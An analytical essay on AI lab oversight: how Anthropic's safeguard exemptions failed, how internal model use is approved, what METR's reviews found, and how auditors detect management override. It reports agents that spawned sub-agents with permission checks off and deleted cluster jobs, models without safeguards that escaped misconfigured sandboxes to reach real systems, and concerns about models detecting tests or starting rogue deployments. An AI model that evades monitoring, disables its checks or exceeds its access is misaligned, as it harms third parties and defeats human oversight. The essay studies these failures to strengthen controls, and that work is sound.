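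Under its procedure for deliberate exemptions, Anthropic planned to vet people carefully, and it had described this vetting as a compensating control for relaxed safeguards. But on the feedback platforms, the outside vendors that supplied the contractors did the vetting. According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by The Next Web, many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", the company's lower category of would-be weapon-makers. A footnote adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to provoke harmful answers so that the company can fix them. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate fixed answers. The gap therefore removed the classifier and its record, and nobody had done the vetting meant to make up for an exemption.

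After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the retained transcripts for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 as high risk.

| Source of the transcripts marked high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Serious help with a biological weapon would probably take repeated exchanges over weeks.

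This is fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but weaker evidence about one determined person. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job would have given such a person a way to misuse the models, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no problems in those 30 is compatible with problems in up to a tenth of all the transcripts, or nearly 40. Reading the other 348 would take a few people a few days.

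The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to choose which transcripts people read, so any harmful transcript it missed would have stayed unread among millions. A lab can estimate how often this happens by planting known harmful transcripts among the rest and counting how many the model finds. Because the search took place up to eleven months after the activity it covered, it could not have stopped anyone even if it had found every harmful transcript.

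A working log might have revealed the gap much sooner. The 1,197 transcripts average three to four a day over the eleven months. If the original classifiers would have flagged a similar number, a week without flags should have looked very odd. This comparison is rough, because Sonnet 5 and the original classifiers may differ in what they flag, and red-teamers probably work in bursts.

The Next Web does not report how Anthropic noticed the gap. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same one.

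### The agents that nobody was recording

Anthropic's August report also describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions, which nobody had revisited, led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster). rud.is reports that people found out about the agents only because of the deletion.

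Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The missing record had already delayed discovery of the incident, and now the company can't tell whether it needs to fix an error-prone agent or a badly behaved one.

The employee may have had a good reason to be exempt from logging. But an exemption that seems tolerable for one person typing questions covers much more activity when that person's agents inherit it, because they can work all night and start more agents. A lab should log each agent separately even if its owner is exempt. It should also configure sensitive clusters to refuse unlogged sessions, which would have stopped this task before it began.

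Agents can do more damage as labs give them more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. The company argues that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that wider access makes the worst failure more damaging. The overall risk falls only if the likelihood of failure falls faster than the damage grows. If accidents become ten times rarer but the typical accident does twenty times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

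Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. In early 2026, an outside tester from the evaluation group METR found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The monitoring system also has to discard most of its alarms so that staff can read the rest. According to thezvi, one filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine ones. A lab tuning such a filter should measure how many real problems it misses as carefully as it measures the reading time saved.

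### A contractor's key to a restricted model

Anthropic learned only from an outside tip in April 2026 about the vendor contractors who had obtained a key to Mythos Preview. A key is a password that programs use to reach a model. According to The Next Web, this one worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers.

Anthropic responded quickly, in 90 minutes, but more than 99 per cent of the contractors' two weeks with Mythos Preview had passed before the company knew. An alert the first time the key was used to access a restricted model might have ended their access two weeks earlier, whereas halving the response time would have ended it only 45 minutes earlier.

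*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported on 22 April that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor's environment. The two accounts may concern the same incident, but neither confirms this.

The contractors broke the rules, while the people affected by the classifier gap were mostly doing their jobs. But the key also gave more access than the work required. A key for rating one model's answers should open only that model and expire when the rating project ends. Before giving the key to a vendor, the lab should check its access limits by trying it on a restricted model.

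### Approved exemptions that lost their compensating control

Testers sometimes have good reason to use a model without its safeguards, for example to measure how well it can attack computers. The compensating control is usually a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to real targets. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which this isolation failed. An outside company's test environment was misconfigured, and Claude models running without their cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorised access to real systems over the internet.

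Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began looking for such incidents in July after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test.

The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also involved internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the missed transcripts and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic said it had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Publishing early was reasonable, but the omission is a good reason to be cautious about a clean result from the vendor transcripts.

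### The remedies of August and September 2026

On 31 August Anthropic announced changes, mainly in response to these testing incidents. One is a classifier that checks whether a model is probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation, state in the prompt what the model must not do, and monitor the whole run.

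Some other measures in the announcement date from a security effort that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

The most useful example for change control comes from training. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding, and Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, and an environment had to pass a new review before it could return.

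A lab could treat its safeguard settings the same way, by removing every exemption that no owner recertifies. This would remove settings that are no longer needed, such as the old instructions behind the deleted jobs. A small lab could avoid a month-long freeze, which holds up other work, by recertifying a twelfth of its settings each month.

Recertification still depends on people taking warnings seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A lab could also require a second person to agree to each dismissal, since dismissing a warning in effect grants an exemption.

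*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an early September measure for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not keep their data. Some businesses need this for privacy, but Anthropic could investigate the classifier gap only because it still had the transcripts. If similar monitoring failed unnoticed for a customer whose data it does not keep, Anthropic would have little or nothing to search afterwards, so the daily test requests would matter even more.

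### How the cases compare

The cases differ in whether anyone meant to grant the exemption and in how the company learned of the problem.

| Case | Intended? | Recorded? | End date? | How the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI prompt, February 2025 | By one employee only | Apparently, since xAI traced the change | None known | Users found the instruction |
| xAI prompt, May 2025 | By whoever bypassed review | Apparently, since xAI knew the time of the change | None known | Users saw strange answers |
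| Vendor classifier gap | For internal use, not for vendors | Transcripts yes, flags no | None known; lasted eleven months | Not reported |
| Unlogged employee's agents | Unclear | No | None known | An agent deleted jobs |
| Contractors' key | No | Not reported | None known; worked for several weeks | An outside tip |
| Tests without cybersecurity safeguards | Missing safeguards yes, internet access no | Transcripts yes | Not reported | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |

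According to the published accounts, none of these problems was discovered because a control raised an alarm. Controls may have caught other problems that went unreported, since a lab has little reason to disclose a bad prompt that an alarm caught in ten minutes.

A lab needs both an exemption register and regular test requests. Regular test requests could have found the vendor gap, but a register would not have ended it, because nobody knew there was an exemption to record. A test request would not have settled whether the cybersecurity testers should have had a model without safeguards, because that is a decision for an approver.

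### A checklist for one prompt change

Suppose an engineer wants to add a sentence to a chatbot's system prompt to shorten its answers to medical questions. The shorter answers might leave out warnings, even though the change looks harmless.

| Question for the reviewer | An answer that passes |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the change, and who asked for it? | A named engineer, at the request of a named product manager |
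| Who is reviewing it? | Someone with medical knowledge who does not report to either of them |
| What text will the model receive? | The complete assembled prompt, old and new, side by side |
| What did the tests find? | Both versions answered the same 500 questions, and no important warning disappeared |
| Could anyone release a different text? | No; the reviewer changed one word after approval and the release program refused it |
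| Who gets it first? | One per cent of users for a day |
| Who is watching, and for what? | The on-call engineer, for missing warnings and complaints |
| How does the lab reverse it? | The on-call engineer restores the old prompt alone; a rehearsal took two minutes |
| Where is the record? | In a log that neither the engineer nor the product manager can edit |

Even with no failures in 500 questions, up to about 0.6 per cent of answers could still lose a warning, so the trial on real users is worth running.

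### A checklist for one classifier exemption

Suppose a vendor asks to let twelve contractors use a model without its biological classifier for six weeks so they can rate answers the classifier would block.

| Question for the reviewer | An answer that passes |
|---|---|
| Why can't they work with the classifier on? | It blocks the answers they have to rate; the request includes examples |
| Who vetted them? | The lab checked each of the twelve itself |
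| Who approved the exemption? | A safeguards specialist whose deadlines do not depend on the ratings |
| What exactly is off? | Blocking only; the classifier still runs and records its flags |
| How does the reviewer know? | A test request from one of the twelve accounts got an answer, and its flag appeared in the log |
| Does the setting affect anyone else? | A search of the live system found it on those twelve accounts and no others |
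| What else can the accounts reach? | One model; a request to a restricted model failed |
| Who reads the flags? | A biologist outside the project, every week |
| When does it end? | The software turns blocking back on after six weeks, and the reviewer repeats the test request to confirm it |

The reviewer can fix some wrong answers quickly, for instance by shortening the list of accounts. But if the test flag does not appear in the log, the exemption should be delayed until it does, even with twelve contractors idle.

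## Approving a model for internal use

A lab should decide whether a model is fit for internal work before that work begins, and the people who want to use the model should not decide alone. In six weeks, a model may write training code, produce data for its successor and grade other models' safety tests. Undoing that work is much harder than restoring an old system prompt, which an engineer can do in two minutes.

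### Why approval at release comes too late

AI companies often use a new model internally weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. By August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

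The copy staff use may have fewer safeguards than the one customers get. For example, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety filters, for a virology trial. Internal models can often also access things that no customer's chatbot can, such as training systems, weights and safety tests.

Delaney and colleagues trace the danger to either a model that misbehaves on its own or an insider who misuses it, and ask about means, motive and opportunity for each. Reviewers deciding whether to release a model mainly consider what strangers could do with it, but reviewers approving internal use also have to consider what the model could do to the company and what an employee could do with the model.

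A lab needs a rule for when a model requires approval. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a public model that also helps to build its successor. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" inside the lab, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. This is the better trigger for approval, because much of the danger comes from the tasks a model does. A model that customers have used safely for months needs a new approval when staff first let it edit training code, and another if they remove a safeguard or widen its permissions.

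A lab has to run a model to test it, so some internal use has to come before the test results. The lab can therefore approve use in stages. In the first stage, testers run the model in an isolated environment with no route to company systems. In the second, a small group uses it for ordinary code. Staff can use it on research systems only in the third stage. Each stage needs its own approval and produces evidence for the next.

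### Six duties

The decision involves six duties, and the lab should name a holder for each.

| Duty | Suitable holder | Who should not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the use | The research lead who wants the model | Nobody excluded |
| Testing the model | An evaluation team | Anyone who works for the proposer |
| Judging the evidence | Specialists who neither trained nor tested the model | The proposer and the testers |
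| Deciding | A named senior executive | The proposer, or anyone whose deadline depends on the answer |
| Stopping the use | Several people, each able to act alone | Nobody excluded |
| Checking afterwards | Internal audit or an outside reviewer | Anyone who signed the approval |

Labs are most likely to merge testing with judging, since the testers know the results best. But testers also choose which tests to run, so someone else has to ask what they left out. The judges should be able to order more tests. They should also look at evidence besides the test results, such as records of how the model behaved in the previous stage. If a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, judges who rely only on the test results will make the same mistake as the testers.

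An AI can help judge whether to approve a model for internal use, but it should not count as one of the judges. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find errors that people missed, but a model's assessment of closely related models is not independent.

Internal use of a model should start only when several people agree, but one person should be enough to stop it. Letting one person stop it makes false alarms more common. If five people each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a model in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is about 10 per cent. If the judges and the decider can usually clear up a false alarm within a day, the lab loses about a tenth of a day's use per month on average.

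Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies to supervise internal use, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They also wanted labs to test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, before any internal use. The six duties could fit their proposal if the board judged and decided while the team monitored the model and stopped it if necessary. Internal audit would still have to check both bodies.

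### Who holds the duties at three labs

Companies' published safety frameworks often leave approval and oversight duties unassigned. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. The scores cover only what companies have published, and some may have better arrangements in practice.

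The table shows the duties at three labs. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns use versions from 2025, so a reviewer should check for later ones.

| Duty | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Testing | Internal experts, sometimes outsiders | Internal teams, sometimes outsiders | Internal teams, sometimes outsiders |
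| Judging | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Deciding | The same two people | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The same body |
| Stopping | No separate holder | Leadership; the board can reverse its decisions | No separate holder |
| Checking | Board, trust and, in some cases, outside reviewers | A committee of the board | An internal safety council |

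At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy and can receive complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer.

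These reports come out every three to six months, and Anthropic can start using a new model between them, so they cannot serve as prior approval. If Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next report then covers whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Anthropic has a separate review process before internal deployment, but its policy does not require anyone from outside the company to take part.

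Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees outside management who have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it, but both must approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because that argument could justify almost any decision to go ahead.

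Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a risk report, even if management does not want one. The trust must approve the reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but the policy does not let the trust suspend the model while they work.

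Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters to judging the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each determine that the public version omits such information, so none of them can block that finding alone.

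The 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted report provide another check, because they can object if the public version is misleading. They know the company well, but they would be criticising a decision made by the people they work for, and none of them has a duty to read the report closely. Anthropic could strengthen this check by asking five of them, chosen at random each time, for a signed opinion.

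OpenAI more clearly separates the people who assess a model from the person who decides whether to approve it. Its framework covers powerful agents used only inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid unwelcome recommendations. Longer terms and appointment by the board committee would reduce that pressure.

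In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its approval procedure to large-scale internal use of models that might greatly speed up AI research. Before such use, somebody has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body has to find it adequate. Google DeepMind has named internal councils that may review safety cases, but its framework does not make clear whether a project's leader can also sit on the council that approves it.

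### How banks challenge their own models

Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades, because they use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who build a model tend to trust it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed.

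Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators generally had to be people who had not built or used the model, and they could have no stake in whether it passed. Barings' internal auditors were competent and independent enough to identify Leeson's conflicting duties, but they lacked the influence to change anything.

An AI lab can apply this test to its own judges. Researchers on its safety team are probably competent, but if most of their wealth is in company shares, a delay may cost them money. Their influence depends on what happens when they say no. A reviewer can check this by asking for the last three proposals the judges rejected or changed. If there are none, either every proposal was sound or the judges have little influence.

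SR 11-7 also let developers do some of the validation, provided an independent person reviewed the work. A lab needs the same flexibility because the people who trained a model often know best where to look for faults.

The comparison with banks fails because labs have weaker evidence. If a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default and 6 per cent do, everybody can see that it was wrong. A lab wants to rule out sabotage that may never have happened before, so it has few outcomes to compare with its predictions. Borrowers also do not change their behaviour because a bank is validating its model, but AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, as Anthropic's policy acknowledges.

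Banks also have supervisors whom they cannot dismiss. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors as a precedent for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named as an example. Gyges is right about that, but an evaluator inside the company can still learn far more than one who reads a finished report. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

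### Why nobody can certify a model as they certify a weapon

The engineers who design an American nuclear weapon do not make the final decision on its safety. A group with members from several organisations studies each weapon system before it enters service and at intervals afterwards, and crews may operate it only under approved safety rules. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash.

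Labs can copy how this system is organised. The certifiers are separate from both the designers and the crews, and they approve a particular design for particular conditions. An internal approval should likewise name the exact version of the model, what it may do and what it may access, and should lapse if any of these changes.

But labs cannot copy the certificate, because nobody yet knows how to produce the numbers. Engineers can burn, drop and crush a weapon's parts, and the parts will obey the same physics in service as they did in the tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk of a powerful model trying to escape human control. When a model scores well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made it safe or only taught it to pass.

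Cotra worries that people are talking about outside auditing before the science is ready for it. An outside reviewer can still usefully confirm that the tests took place, that the results support the lab's argument, and that the people who signed were allowed to sign. A lab should call this a review of its evidence and procedure, because staff might reasonably relax other precautions if it called the model "certified".

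### What METR's reviews found in 2026

METR has often agreed with companies that their models posed low risk, but found that the companies had not shown this very well. It was fairly favourable in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It thought Anthropic had presented most of its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but wanted more analysis in places.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical. It did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to an updated version of METR's review.

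Sixteen people are too few to settle such a question. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, as many as 17 per cent of comparable staff could have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but respondents could still make the same mistakes, because colleagues at one company may share blind spots about a model they helped to build.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how each company used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

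In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the company's safeguards were strong. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

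If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, its approval should not carry over to a stronger successor. The approval should also expire fairly soon, because staff keep finding ways to draw more capability from the same model.

The terms of these reviews limit how far readers can rely on them. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave much fuller access but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

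In the four-company study, participants could not veto the final report, but any company could have silently withdrawn before agreeing to release its private information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

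Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The concern is fair, but METR did publish its finding that Anthropic had failed to support an important conclusion. The greater weakness is that Anthropic could keep using the model whatever METR found.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules in the United States and Europe bear on internal use.

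| Rule | Start | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published approach to managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and regular summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers |
| EU code of practice | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025 | A description of how the developer uses the model, including to build other models, and protection against insider threats |

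Delaney and colleagues explain that the California and New York laws require developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Developers must also send summaries of the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But they write their own plans, and neither law sets a minimum standard, so a lab could comply with a plan that lets one executive propose, judge and approve everything.

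California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic has, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, this scope exclusion means Anthropic might be able to violate the approval procedure in its main policy without breaking the law.

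The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who cannot certify a model can still check ten approvals from the past year to see whether anyone signed the same one twice.

The EU code applies only to companies that sign it, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done. Other developers have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, which does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use. The code comes closest to requiring separation of duties. It distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance about it. It recommends that the executive who monitors risk not also be in charge of research or product development.

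Delaney and colleagues suggest putting the information about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, to avoid helping a dishonest employee. Charnock and colleagues think labs could at least disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model, and how senior they are. Outsiders could then tell whether the model's users were a few leaders or half the company.

### Whether the strongest models should stay inside

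On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

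Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from asking it for help with a weapon, and lets the company watch a few thousand users more closely than it could hundreds of millions. But a model that resists control could do the most lasting damage inside the company's own systems, by influencing how the lab trains the model's successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

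Keeping a model internal also prevents customers, independent researchers and rival companies from finding faults that its developer missed. Delaney and colleagues warned in April that companies might hold back models that speed up AI research to avoid helping competitors. The gap between internal and public models would then widen, and the internal ones would become more attractive to thieves.

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause makes internal approval more important, because staff may use a model for longer before anyone outside the lab sees it. A lab should record its decision not to release a model separately from its decision to use it internally, and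 give reasons for each. If the lab considers a model too dangerous to release, that is a reason to examine its internal use more closely.

### An approval record for an invented model

Suppose a lab has finished training a model called Heron, and the head of training research wants it to write training code. Heron has passed the first two stages (isolated tests and ordinary programming). The record for the third stage might look like this.

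| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron, version 41, with its normal safeguards |
| Proposed by | The head of training research |
| Permitted use | Agents for 60 named researchers write and test training code; a person reviews each change before it takes effect |
| Out of reach | Weight storage, log settings, safety tests and Heron's own monitoring |
| Tested by | The evaluation team, which reports to the head of safety, and an outside tester |
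| Judged by | Two specialists who neither trained nor tested Heron |
| Decided by | The chief risk officer |
| Cannot approve | Anyone in training research, anyone who tested Heron, anyone with a bonus tied to the project, any AI agent |
| Can stop it alone | Either specialist, the chief risk officer, the head of internal audit, the security engineer on call |
| Checked by | Internal audit after 30 days, reporting to the board |
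| Ends | After 90 days |

One specialist thought the tests left some doubt about whether Heron could detect that it was being tested. The chief risk officer therefore limited use to ten researchers for the first two weeks, and the record quotes the specialist's doubt. If Heron later misbehaves, an investigator can see what the lab knew when it approved the model for internal use.

The record also contains a request from eight of the researchers to exempt their agents from monitoring. They are working on a secret new design, which the monitoring staff could otherwise read about. The head of training research supports the request.

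Their concern about secrecy is reasonable, but the exemption would leave serious errors unrecorded. If the eight researchers' agents together take 40,000 actions a day, and one in 100,000 is seriously wrong, there would be about 36 such errors in 90 days. The chief risk officer refuses the request and approves a narrower arrangement.

| Question | What the researchers asked for | What the lab approved |
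|---|---|---|
| What is switched off? | Monitoring and logging | Neither; fewer people may read the logs |
| Whom does it cover? | "The design team" | Eight named researchers and their agents, each agent with its own account |
| Who reads the warnings? | Nobody | Two security staff cleared for the project, who can open the logs only together |
| Who signed? | The head of training research, whose signature does not count | The head of security and the chief risk officer |
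| When does it end? | After 90 days | After 30 days |

The lab also writes down in advance what will end or suspend the approval, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

| Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A daily test action produces no warning in the logs within an hour | The affected agents stop until the logs work again |
| An agent tries to change its monitoring or reach a forbidden system | Heron stops throughout the company |
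| Heron gets more training or wider permissions | The approval lapses, and testing begins again |
| Someone who signed turns out to work for the proposer | The approval lapses until another person has judged the evidence |
| New tests show that Heron can do more than the judges assumed | The judges reconsider within a week |

Stopping Heron doesn't remove the changes it has made. The lab should label each change Heron makes from the start and, after a withdrawal, have people review them again, beginning with any that affect monitoring or the training of later models. If the 60 researchers' agents make 300 changes a day, they will make 4,500 in three working weeks. At ten minutes each, the second review would take 750 hours, or about 19 people for a week. If Heron misbehaved during the first two weeks, when only ten researchers could use it, there would be about 500 changes to review, which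 two people could do in a week.

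## Executives and owners who can waive the rules

In the Heron example, the chief risk officer refused to let eight researchers switch off monitoring for their agents. The lab's chief executive could immediately overrule that decision, or replace the officer with someone who would approve the request. Separation of duties has this weakness because whoever sets it up can usually undo it. The directors have authority over the chief executive, and any owners with enough votes can replace the directors.

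Accountants call it management override when a senior person uses their authority to set aside a control that otherwise works. An engineer who wants to misuse a model has to get past the controls, but an executive can tell the engineer who runs a control to change it. That engineer may see the request as an ordinary instruction. For example, FTX's programmers wrote Alameda's exemptions because Sam Bankman-Fried asked them to.

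Finance and nuclear policy have similar controls on ordinary staff but treat the person at the top very differently. Auditors assume that any executive might override the controls, and they look for signs of it. American nuclear policy lets the president order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

### How auditors look for override

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Under its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, auditors should carry out three tests aimed specifically at management override. Many other countries follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose current fraud standard is *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). It requires similar tests at every company, however low the auditor thinks the risk is, so nobody has to accuse an executive to justify them.

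The first test covers journal entries, the individual lines in a company's books. Most come from routine transactions and pass through ordinary controls, so an executive who wants to inflate profits may have someone add an entry by hand. The PCAOB lists some typical signs, such as an entry that is in a seldom-used account, comes from someone who does not normally make entries, appears at the end of the period with little explanation, or contains round numbers. The IAASB also requires auditors to obtain evidence that they have the complete list of entries, since a dishonest executive could leave the false ones out.

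Auditors also check accounting estimates, such as the share of customers' debts that will go unpaid, by comparing past estimates with what happened. Suppose a company estimates 2 per cent every year, and the true figures are 3, 4 and 3 per cent. Each low estimate raised that year's reported profits. If honest estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of three low estimates in a row is one in eight. That is weak evidence of dishonesty, but a good reason to examine this year's estimate closely.

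The last test is whether large, unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. That would have been hard to show for a $65 billion credit line to the chief executive's own hedge fund. Warning signs include needless complexity, an undisclosed connection with another party, and a deal that lets the company hit a financial target.

A lab's internal auditors could adapt all three tests.

| Test in a financial audit | Equivalent at a lab |
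|---|---|
| Entries that somebody made by hand | Changes to permissions, prompts or logs outside the normal release program, especially by or for an executive |
| Past estimates against results | Past risk assessments against later incidents, to see whether they usually erred on the side of going ahead |
| Purpose of unusual transactions | Exemptions that a senior person requested, with the reason and who benefited |

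Auditors must also vary their tests unpredictably and ask the staff who process entries whether they have noticed anything improper. At a lab, the equivalent would be to ask the engineer who changed a setting at an executive's request. That engineer may have thought the request odd but not worth a formal complaint.

The 2025 revision to the international standard adds what IAASB (2025) calls a "fraud lens" for assessing risks, and clearer steps for auditors who suspect fraud. Auditors must find out how a company's whistleblower programme works, if it has one, and how management handles the allegations it receives. The revision applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first affect most companies in their 2027 audits.

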